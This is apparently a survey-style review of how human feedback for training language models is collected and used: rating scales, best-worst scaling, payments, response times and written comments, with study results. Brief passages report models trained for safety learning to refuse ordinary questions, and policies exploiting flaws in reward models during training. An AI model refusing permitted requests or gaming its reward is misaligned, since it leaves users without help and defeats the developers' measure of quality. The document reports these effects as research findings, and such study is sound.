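People were more consistent with themselves when they made choices than when they gave ratings, but they did not agree more with each other. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports higher agreement for ratings, at 0.51 against 0.39. Both figures were calculated after filtering, which removed inconsistent raters from the ratings and contested outputs from the choices. This filtering raises agreement by selection, and may not raise it equally for ratings and choices.

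*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on drift. Workers rated the sentiment of 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 to 4. For 180 of these terms, the same worker rated the term again minutes to days later, and changed the rating 37% of the time. Changes became more common as the interval grew. When a rating changed, it moved by 1.27 points on average, so the average change across all repeats was about 0.5 points. On a scale from 0 to 10, that would be about 0.6 points, or three times the difference between 7.2 and 7.4.

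Open-ended answers from chatbots leave more room for disagreement than single words do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, who moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" to give a score from 1 to 100. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the interface hid the number to avoid anchoring people's judgements. Eight people who rated the same answer to the same prompt gave it scores of 21, 50, 59, 64, 77, 79, 96 and 100, a standard deviation of about 26 points. If that spread were typical, a developer would need about 1,300 raters per answer to separate two answers whose true averages were 72 and 74. Fewer would be enough if the same people rated both answers, because differences in their leniency would cancel out. Some of the spread may also reflect real differences in taste, which a better scale would not remove.

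### Sliders in translation research

Translation researchers nevertheless moved from comparisons to sliders. According to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), evaluators in the 1990s used five levels with vague definitions, such as "much meaning" for a 3. WMT, the field's main annual contest, later relied on comparisons between systems. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so the organisers switched to Direct Assessment, in which raters place each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. The finer scale also made it easier to adjust for differences between raters.

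A slider with 100 positions doesn't give 100 meaningful levels. *Remedy* (2025), which trains a model to score translations, treats two translations as equally good if their slider scores differ by less than 25 points, and describes this as the common understanding. At that resolution, a slider has about five distinguishable levels, roughly as many as a graded label. In *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024), three people scored translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. One scored more harshly than the other two. Another's median score for a set of control translations was above the threshold for poor work, although the researchers expected those translations to be poor. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the translations themselves, was 0.67 on one set of texts and 0.66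 on another.

Sliders work in translation contests mainly because the organisers need only an average for each system. If a single score had a random error of 25 points, an average over 500 sentences would have an error of about 1 point. Training a reward model requires information about individual chatbot answers, and nobody collects 500 scores for each answer. The model can still average out some of the error by learning from many similar examples.

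Another way to get a precise number is to calculate it from simpler judgements. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, which *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes, experts mark each error in a translation, choose its category and rate it as major or minor. A formula then weights the errors and combines them into a score. *Remedy* treats differences of 0.1 on this 25-point scale as meaningful, since even a punctuation mistake changes the score. Raters never have to choose between 7.2 and 7.4, but the formula's designer has to decide how much each error matters.

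### Correcting the scale

The usual correction is to standardise each rater's scores,

$$z_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\bar{s}_j}{\mathrm{sd}_j}$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the rater's average score and $\mathrm{sd}_j$ the standard deviation of that rater's scores. Without random error, the lenient and harsh raters of the egg answers both end up with 0.80 for A, 0.61 for C and −1.41 for D.

Standardising assumes that the raters scored answers of similar quality. If one rater saw only excellent answers, standardising would give the weakest of them scores as low as another rater's worst answers. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) avoids this when comparing translation systems by having each rater score the same number of sentences from every system, so a harsh rater lowers every system's average equally. *Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech* (2020) uses a mixed-effects model, which estimates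 each system's quality while accounting for how lenient each rater is and how difficult each sentence is.

These corrections fix only part of the problem. In the 2018 comparison of formats, standardising raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28, so most of the disagreement had other causes. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) reports a larger effect. Using relative scores instead of absolute ones raised agreement on how grammatical a text was from 0.18 to 0.41, and on plausibility from 0.28 to 0.41. The researchers conclude that raters ordered the items similarly but used the scale differently. That doesn't explain why agreement on translation quality fell from 0.79 to 0.51.

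Anchors, which are examples with a fixed score, give raters a shared reference. Kiritchenko and Mohammad supplied example words for both ends and the middle of their scale, but workers still changed 37% of repeated ratings.

Averaging does more. Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected twenty ratings per term, split them at random into two groups of ten, and ranked all the terms by each group's average. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. The Spearman-Brown formula relates this reliability, $R_n$ for an average of $n$ ratings, to the reliability $R_1$ of a single rating:

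$$R_n=\frac{n\,R_1}{1+(n-1)R_1}$$

If the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.95, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.66 for one rating, 0.85 for three and 0.90 for five. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If everyone overrates long answers, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the bias.

### Best-worst scaling

Choices can also produce real-valued scores without anyone using a numerical scale. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst. These two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two open. After many such questions, each item gets the score

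$$s(i)=\frac{\text{times chosen as best}-\text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. An item that raters chose as best in six of eight questions and never as worst scores 0.75. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out that people may reinterpret part of a rating scale as they see more examples. In best-worst scaling they have no scale to reinterpret.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with ratings, using the same number of answers from workers for each. Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.98, against 0.95 for ratings, and needed 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. The difference was greatest for complex items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings.

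Answering a best-worst question takes longer than rating one word, but the researchers didn't compare times. By their figures, best-worst scaling would save time if each question took less than about three times as long as a rating. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that picking and labelling one of four words took only 1.5 times as long as labelling a single word. With chatbot answers, the time spent reading four texts could cancel out the advantage.

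Disagreement between raters is also useful here. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) explains that if people can't agree which of two words is more intense, the words get similar scores, which is the right result. Ordinary measures of agreement would count the same disagreement as a fault in the data.

### When scores and choices conflict

If scores and choices measured the same thing, people would choose the answer with the higher score. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers converted the scores into choices and checked whether they matched the choices annotators made directly.

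| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the headline disagreement between the two methods, about 60%, therefore comes from ties. When both methods produced a winner, people's scores and choices favoured the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Agreement is still poor. Given how often each result occurred, the two methods would have agreed by chance in 33% of the human cases, not far below the actual 40.6%.

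The study doesn't establish that the same people gave both kinds of judgement, so some of the conflict may be ordinary disagreement between raters. When four people compared the same answers, the fourth agreed with the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by only one side counted as half a match. The two kinds of judgement matched much better in HelpSteer2, where the same raters gave both, but a rater who has just scored two answers is likely to choose the one they scored higher.

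The format also affected the evaluation of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the picks from the reward model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and those from the one trained on scores won 39.2%, up from 33.9% without a reward model. When people scored the answers instead, the order reversed by a very small margin, with gains of 4.3 points for choices and 5 for scores. A test that uses comparisons may therefore favour models trained on comparisons.

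### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum tried to avoid the weaknesses of rating scales by asking for prices. After choosing the better of two answers, a labeller states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Someone might pay \$3 to replace the egg answer that gives the wrong cooking time and 20 cents to remove the pointless remark about protein. Money is a familiar scale on which \$5 is worth five times as much as \$1. The same scale can also be used across prompts, which is necessary according to the impossibility theorem for binary labels.

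Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements on answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset. Five people labelled the data, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers with experience of similar work. The labellers reported informally that stating a price took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. For part of the data, instead of asking for prices, the researchers set the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asked labellers to value the others relative to it. To make labellers' values comparable, the researchers propose dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, which corrects for differences in spread as standardising does.

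The payment $w_i$ for moving from answer $y_i$ to the better answer $y'_i$ becomes the target of a least-squares loss:

$$\min_r\;\sum_i\Big(r(x_i,y'_i)-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\Big)^2$$

Whitfill and Slocum's version of DPO, cardinal DPO (CDPO), uses the same least-squares loss as REBEL, but with a person's payment in place of the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers. They prove that, with enough accurate payments to cover every prompt and pair of answers, fitting a reward model to the payments and maximising its average reward always selects the developer's preferred model. The proof assumes that money is worth the same to the labeller whichever answer they get.

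The evidence that the payments are accurate is limited. Each training item has a payment from only one labeller. On a small shared set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how closely their payments matched. The payments were hypothetical, although the researchers cite a finding from experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ much. The researchers also offered bonuses for agreeing with other labellers, which could encourage people to guess a typical payment instead of stating their own.

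The researchers give an example of a high payment and an example of a low one. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so the original answer had probably been corrupted before labelling. Another labeller valued a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" at 0.13. The examples make sense, but distinguishing a broken answer from a slightly informal one doesn't require a continuous scale.

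As a further check, the researchers trained one model on payments and another on binary choices, and had both predict payments on new pairs. The model trained on payments had a 56% lower mean squared error, which shows that the payments contain a pattern a model can learn. The result doesn't show that the payments measure what a developer cares about, because a model trained on payments should predict them better than one that has never seen any.

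### Three experiments with payments

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. For each prompt, they chose the better answer and put a price on it, and then they said which model they preferred. DPO gives every comparison the same weight, so it tends to select the model that wins on two of the three prompts. CDPO can select the other model if its single win is worth more to the labeller.

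Over 401 cases, CDPO selected the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods picked different models in only 48 cases. The published percentages imply that CDPO alone was right in 32 of these and DPO alone in 4, while in the other 12 the labeller liked both models equally. This is good evidence that payments help settle close decisions, and that counting wins is usually enough. Two features of the experiment may have increased the difference. Labellers who had just priced three improvements could add up the prices before choosing a model. The researchers also piloted several ways of setting up the labelling and expanded the one that looked promising.

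The second experiment simulated payments with a reward model instead of asking people. CDPO learned from the exact difference between the reward model's scores for two answers, while DPO learned only which score was higher. When each method was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CDPO's improvement in average reward over the untuned model was 50% larger than DPO's. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. It gained most on pairs with a large difference in reward.

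Whitfill and Slocum infer that payments would be worthwhile even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. The training curves support a ratio closer to a seventh, and only for payments without human error. The same reward model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The experiment therefore measures what accurate real-valued feedback could contribute, but does not test whether people can provide it.

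**Real payments and ordinary training.** The third experiment trained the same Mistral model on the human payments. Most of the measures below are the share of new pairs where the trained model's implied reward was higher for the answer people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
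|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO ordered about as many pairs correctly as DPO, but it did better on the more important pairs and worse on style. Weighting by payment has the same weakness as the earlier check, since CDPO had trained on payments. The importance weights are better evidence because they come from a separate judge. Both style percentages are exact ninths, so the style subset may be very small.

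The low scores are a bigger problem. Both models scored barely above chance when all pairs counted equally, and below chance when Claude weighted the pairs by importance. On Arena-Hard, CDPO beat GPT-4 55% more often than DPO did, but it still lost on about 94% of the 500 prompts, so its lead over DPO was only about ten wins. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two models differed by less than half a percentage point.

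The results also depended heavily on the KL weight $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO's accuracy on equally counted pairs was 65.0% and DPO's was 50.0%, a far larger lead than at 0.1. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. CDPO did at least as well as DPO on every measure that the researchers repeated at these settings, but swings of this size suggest a problem with the training or the test. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026, so the gain from human payments in ordinary training remains uncertain.

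### Agreement as a measure of strength

A developer can also infer the strength of a preference from how many raters share it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with ResponseRank, which sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce the order. Suppose all four raters prefer A to D, but only three of four prefer A to C. If the reward model's gaps for these comparisons are $s_D$ and $s_C$, the probability that it assigns to the observed order is

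$$P=\frac{e^{s_D}}{e^{s_D}+e^{s_C}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which pushes both gaps to be positive. Gaps of 2 for D and 1 for C give a probability of 0.49, and swapping the gaps gives 0.22. Training therefore favours the larger gap for D, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is the same either way. The method uses only the order of the strengths, so it doesn't need a common numerical scale.

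Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Ranking by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points compared with Bradley-Terry. It also matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the strength that raters stated, "slight" or "clear", added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The researchers attribute the small gain to noise in the stated strengths and to having too few pairs with different labels to rank against each other.

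This is some of the best evidence that preference strength helps, and it comes from counting coarse votes. But every pair needed four judgements, and the experiment compared methods on the same pairs, so it doesn't show whether a developer would gain more by using the extra judgements on new pairs. Vote shares also measure how many people hold a preference, which can differ from how much it matters, as in the case of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice.

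### Response times

Another possible measure of strength is the time that a rater takes to choose. Researchers usually model this with drift diffusion, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. A large difference in reward pushes the evidence quickly to one boundary, while a small one lets it wander. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a version in which, with the boundaries at +1 and −1 and a difference $\mu$ between the rewards,

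$$P(\text{first answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{\tanh\mu}{\mu}$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of $2\mu$. In the second, $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the average decision time, which is 1 when the answers are equally good.

| Bradley-Terry gap | Better answer wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |

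Between gaps of 3 and 5, the win rate hardly changes, but the decision time falls by about a third. Decision times are therefore most useful where binary choices are least informative. If $Y$ is +1 when the first answer wins and −1 when it loses, dividing the average of $Y$ by the average time gives $\mu$ exactly. For linear reward models, the paper proves that the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding decision times removes this exponential growth. Its experiments use simulated data and choices between images.

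Response times are very easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that researchers can recover them from time stamps even in experiments designed for other purposes. With long texts, however, raters spend most of the recorded time reading. If two answers take 40 seconds to read, skimming one paragraph may shorten the response time more than an easy decision would.

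Kaufmann and colleagues found that ranking by response time improved accuracy in simulations, where it matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% of the data. It didn't help on MultiPref, even though they only compared times from the same rater. They suggest that the raters' other tasks, such as grading and justifying the preference, obscured the decision time. A dataset in which people only choose would be a fairer test.

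### A model judge's probabilities

Language models that act as judges often use scales poorly too. GPT-3.5 gave most of the answers in Bansal and colleagues' study a 5 or a 6 out of 7, and its scores left 57.4% of pairs tied. A developer with access to the judge's token probabilities can recover finer differences by averaging over the scores that it might have written:

$$\bar{s}=\sum_{k=1}^{7}k\,p(k)$$

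Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, and answer C a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 6 for both, but the averages are 6.4 and 5.7. With only two levels, 0 and 1, the average is the probability of a 1. Su and colleagues used this probability as the graded reward for answers that a rule couldn't verify.

The extra decimals come from the judge's uncertainty about which number to write, so they don't necessarily measure quality. An answer certain to get a 4 has the same average as one equally likely to get a 1 or a 7. The average also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, as do human ratings, which makes them hard to interpret too.

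## Whether written feedback adds information that scores lack

Written feedback could help for two reasons. A comment may contain information that a score leaves out, such as "make it six". Or the model may learn more easily from words, because it can already use words like "toxic" and "helpful" before training starts, while it has to learn the meaning of a new reward token from examples. A developer should pay people to write comments in the first case, but in the second it might be enough to rename the coarse labels using familiar words.

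To help separate these explanations, some researchers keep the information the same and change only its form, while others add comments to labels and measure what the comments contribute.

### Five levels, written as words

In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) replaced Quark's reward tokens with text. Their method, ALT, follows Quark's loop of sampling, sorting and conditional training. For toxicity, they kept GPT-2 large, the Perspective API and the five equal groups, but labelled the groups "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". A phrase identifies one of five groups, as a token does, so neither can carry more than 2.32 bits.

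Replacing Quark's tokens with phrases reduced toxicity from 0.148 to 0.082 and hardly changed fluency. The phrases contain no extra information about the texts, so toxicity probably fell because GPT-2 already associated "nontoxic" with a certain kind of writing.

However, the comparison is weakened because the Perspective API changes over time, and the researchers trained their own model but took Quark's from its original developers. Quark's model scored 0.196 in 2022 but 0.148 when the researchers retested it in late 2023. They probably trained and tested ALT with the same version of the API, whereas Quark was trained with an older one. A version of ALT with five arbitrary words, or with the phrases in reverse order, would have shown more directly whether the phrases' meaning mattered.

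The comparison with PPO is even weaker. The paper reports 62% less toxicity than PPO, but PPO's score of 0.218 comes from the older version of the API. If the update lowered PPO's score by the same proportion as Quark's, PPO would now score about 0.165, and ALT's toxicity would be about 50% lower than PPO's.

The researchers' experiment on summaries of Reddit posts is fairer, because they trained both the Quark and ALT models themselves. They started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human summaries, and sorted its outputs with one reward model. Quark labelled the sorted outputs with five new tokens, and ALT labelled them with the words "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible". GPT-4 then compared 1,000 summaries from each model with PPO's.

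| Training | Reward-model score | Wins against PPO | Average length | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.89 | not reported | 31 | none |
| PPO | 3.38 | not applicable | 68 | 116,000 |
| Quark's tokens | 3.52 | 36% | 49 | 19,000 |
| ALT, five words | 3.58 | 50% | 46 | 19,000 |
| ALT, free comments | 2.82 | 33% | 33 | 12,000 |

Written feedback barely improved the reward-model score, but it raised the win rate by 14 percentage points. Length doesn't explain the difference, since ALT's summaries were slightly shorter than Quark's. On 100 news articles, the win rates were 48% and 40%, a gap too small to mean much with so few articles.

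Abadal Lloret and colleagues also say that ALT matched PPO with about 20% of the training samples, where each sample is a prompt. The model wrote 96 summaries for each prompt and trained on ten of them, so the saving in computation is much smaller than the saving in prompts.

### The same judgement in words and digits

In a third experiment, Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared feedback in words with feedback in numbers. GPT-3.5 sorted a 2.8-billion-parameter model's replies into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". One version of the model was trained on these labels. The other was trained on the same labels converted to the format of SteerLM, an earlier method that conditions a model on numerical scores, so "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2". Each label had exactly one numerical equivalent, so both versions received the same judgements.

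With written feedback, the number of replies in the best category rose by 49%, and the number of harmful replies fell by half. With scores, the model also became less harmful, but mainly by refusing to answer or giving unrelated answers. It didn't give more replies in the two most helpful categories, and its text became much less fluent.

This is the clearest evidence that the form of a label matters, because the judge, the information and the training procedure were the same. Both formats contained the words "harmful" and "helpful", so the main difference was whether "very" or "2" expressed the degree. But GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the final scores, and the digits came from a simplified version of SteerLM. A larger model might also interpret "helpful:2" correctly.

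### A reward model that writes the better answer

A reward model can also make better use of its existing labels if it learns to generate text instead of outputting a score. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model this way using ordinary binary preference labels. The model learns to write the preferred answer when given the rejected one, and to copy the preferred answer when given that.

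To score a new answer, the reward model writes its own version, and the method compares the two:

- Each token before the first difference gets +1.
- After that, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written a different one at that point.
- Later tokens that match get 0.

If the reward model has learned to turn egg answer D into answer A, "Ten" gets −1 because the two answers differ at the first word. The words "minutes in boiling water" get 0 if the reward model would also continue "Ten" that way. This penalizes the mistake even though no person marked it.

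Zhou and colleagues trained 2- and 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks and used GPT-4 to compare the results. To separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of where its rewards were placed, they added up the token rewards and gave the total at the end of the answer. PPO with this single reward beat ordinary PPO in 67% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. With separate token rewards, the range was 68% to 88%.

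The new reward model was also less prone to two common errors. In one dataset of dialogue summaries, 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer ones. Ordinary PPO raised the average length of the smaller model's summaries from 147 to 162, while the new method raised it only to 149. When trained for safety with ordinary PPO, the models learned to refuse questions, and the smaller model's helpfulness score fell from −3.5 to −9.6. With token rewards from the new method, it fell only to −4.1, and the answers were also safer.

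The paper's "language feedback" contains no written comments. Both kinds of reward model were trained on the same pairs of answers. The ordinary one learned only to score the better answer higher, while the new one had to predict every word of it. The gain therefore comes from the training task, not from additional human information.

### Why the free comments failed

In the last row of the ALT table, the feedback did contain more information. GPT-3.5 wrote a short comment on each summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the model trained on these comments instead of the five words. The trained model won 51% of comparisons with the starting model, which is no better than chance, and 33% of comparisons with PPO.

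This failure doesn't show that models can't use detailed comments, because several other things changed too. The comments came from GPT-3.5, which had to keep them to ten words, while a different judge assigned the five levels. The model also trained on fewer prompts. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and they consider this the most likely cause of the failure.

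The formula for feedback-conditioned policies shows why contradictions are so harmful. Suppose half of a model's summaries are good. If a judge praises 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, asking the model for a praised summary raises the share of good ones from 50% to 90%. If the judge praises 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, the share rises only to 60%.

Conditional training is also a poor way to use the details in a comment. A typical criticism, "Lacks coverage of trip details and wife's perspective", is specific to one post. But to get a good summary, a developer has to condition the model on praise such as "Accurate, concise, and covers main points well", which adds little information beyond "Excellent". Methods that let a model revise its answer, such as RL from Text Feedback, can use the criticism itself.

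### Right choices for wrong reasons

People's comments may be more useful for training the reward model. Many recent reward models are generative, meaning that they are language models that read two answers, write a comparison and then name the better one. Developers usually reward them for naming the answer that people preferred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the preferred answer is too easy to guess. With only two options, a wrong argument leads to the right choice about half the time, whereas in mathematics it seldom leads to the right answer.

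Suppose a reward model identifies the decisive fault in 60% of pairs and guesses in the other 40%. It chooses the right answer in 80% of pairs, but its reasons are unsound in a quarter of those. Training rewards these lucky guesses as much as the sound judgements.

Wang and colleagues found about this level of error in practice on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34% and a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model for 44%. The researchers judged reasons flawed if the model's main points overlapped too little with those in the human comment, so a good reason that the annotator didn't mention could count as a flaw.

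To check this measure, the researchers labelled 49 model-written critiques as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini classified 24 of them correctly on its own, and 42 when it compared their main points with a human comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 and 45 correctly. This is fairly direct evidence that human comments contain information the judging model lacks. However, the sample is small, and if the researchers consulted the comments when labelling the critiques, the test favours the method that uses them.

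They then added this comparison to the reward. An answer in an invalid format gets −1 and a wrong choice gets 0. A correct choice gets

$$R = 1+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[S(h,c)>0.5\big]$$

where $h$ is the human comment, $c$ is the reward model's critique, $S$ is the overlap between their main points, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. Suppose an annotator preferred answer A because D's cooking time is wrong. A reward model that also chooses A, but because it sounds friendlier, gets 1. One that mentions the cooking time gets $1+\lambda$.

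Most preference data has no comments, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for pairs without them. It has to keep learning during training because the reward model's critiques change. When the researchers gave the bonus only on pairs with comments, the result was worse than using no comments at all.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but that isn't the average of its seven scores.) The difference was larger when each reward model was used to train a policy. In comparisons by four judging models, the policy trained with the help of comments won 52% of the time and the other policy won 39%.

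### A second team's results

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison with other models and got a much weaker result. Their dataset had 60,000 labelled pairs, 12,000 of them with human comments from HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training of the reward model | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitating the human comments | 61.41% | 65.20% |
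| Preference labels | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Labels plus a bonus for overlap with comments | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| Labels plus key points from comments | 69.22% | 70.32% |

The overlap bonus made almost no difference here. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor's method and may have tuned it less carefully than their own, but the result still casts doubt on the gain originally reported.

They argue that turning a comment into a single number wastes most of it. In their method, one model learns from human comments to list the key points that a good critique of two answers should cover. Another checks whether the reward model's critique matches, omits or misstates each point. If it matches $m$ points, omits $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

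$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that gets two points right, omits one and misstates one scores $4/7$, or 0.57. This score is added to the reward for a correct choice. When all the reward model's attempts at a pair are wrong, GRPO would have no learning signal, so the reward model revises one attempt using the key points and is trained on the revision if it leads to the right choice.

This raised accuracy by about three percentage points over labels alone, but human comments were only part of the reason. After learning from the comments, the model that lists key points trained further on preference labels. Without this further training, Gemma3-12B's average accuracy was 66.7%, below the 67.4% for labels alone. When the researchers used key points only on the 12,000 pairs with comments, the average was also 67.4%. The comments were therefore useful as a starting point for criteria that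 the method could refine and apply to the other 48,000 pairs.

Results also improved as the number of comments rose from none to 12,000. But Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, had converted the comments into key points and labelled examples for the checker, so adding comments may have added some of that model's knowledge to the training data as well as the annotators'.

### Comments during training

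The comments in HelpSteer3 are about a fixed set of answers. As a policy trains, its answers change, and it may start to exploit faults in the reward model that no existing comment covers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) therefore collected new assessments at intervals. An expert wrote assessments of the policy's latest outputs, and the reward model, a small model, learned from them before training continued.

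The "expert" was a stronger language model. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each assessment was a long written evaluation followed by a score. The researchers defined the best possible result by training each policy directly on the expert's scores for every output, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The table shows how much of the resulting improvement other methods achieved with fewer assessments.

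| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guidelines based on the assessments | 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

These savings don't measure the value of the comments, because in the baseline the expert scores every output. Any reward model would make that unnecessary, including one trained on scores alone. For the research plans, the written guidelines did no better than a reward model without guidance.

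Two further tests on the stories are more informative. Ye and Benton trained one reward model on only the scores from as many assessments as in their largest fine-tuning run. The policy began to exploit it within 200 training steps in every round, much sooner than with the full assessments. This suggests that the text helped, but the scores-only model also predicted a number directly, while the other wrote an evaluation before giving its score, which might have made it more reliable even without the expert's text.

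In the other test, the reward model learned from either the expert's comments and scores or the comments alone. Both versions achieved about 80% of the possible improvement, so the scores added nothing measurable to the comments. The researchers ran each method only once or twice.

### Information for which purpose?

How informative a comment is depends on the question being asked. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a preprint from August that has not been peer reviewed, makes this point by estimating how many bits each kind of feedback in the HelpSteer3 data provides about a given target. A binary choice provides most of the information needed to predict which answer most annotators preferred, and scores and comments add little.

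That result is almost guaranteed, because the target is itself a binary label and each annotator's own choice counts towards the majority. The comments were much more informative about how strongly the annotator preferred an answer. Once the direction of the preference was known, they provided 0.89 bits about its strength, and practically none when the researchers shuffled the comments between annotators. Without ties, strength has three levels and can contain at most 1.58 bits, so the comments provided more than half of that information.

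A developer who wants to know the strength can ask for a one-click grade, though. The case for comments depends more on what a grade can't express, such as the fault and its correction. The preprint has only weak evidence on this. It represents texts as lists of numbers and compares the difference between two answers with the difference between the comments on them. The two differences point in only slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Comments could produce that much similarity just by mentioning an answer's topic.

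The preprint also claims that comments help explain why annotators disagree. But its analysis of disagreement used only the text of the answers, so it doesn't support that claim.

### Wrong comments and comments by models

A wrong comment can do more harm than a wrong preference label, which affects only one comparison. The separate reward in RL from Text Feedback protects against wrong comments, but it only works for tasks where a program or another judge can check the answers. For a poem or a condolence letter, the comment may be the only evidence of quality.

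Annotators can also give different comments that are all valid. One may reject an answer because it is vague and another because it is cold, and CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators showed almost no agreement on their reasons. A reward for matching one person's comment therefore penalises some valid reasons, although a model that learns from thousands of comments may average out some of these differences.

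Using a language model to write the comments reduces the cost but introduces other problems. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) identify the quality of the feedback as the main bottleneck when models criticise their own work. Having several copies of a model debate an answer may not help, because they have the same blind spots. Feedback from tools, such as a failed software test, avoids this problem, though the model may still misunderstand the cause of the failure.

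Comments from a stronger model can work well, but results with them don't show whether human comments add enough to justify their cost. Of the experiments above, only the two on HelpSteer3 used human comments.

### What the same rater time could buy

Writing a comment takes longer than recording a preference, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount of rater time.

| Comparison | Do the words add information? | Is rater time equal? |
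|---|---|---|
| Phrases or reward tokens | No | Yes, an automatic scorer judged the texts |
| Words or digits | No | Yes, both used the same judgements by GPT-3.5 |
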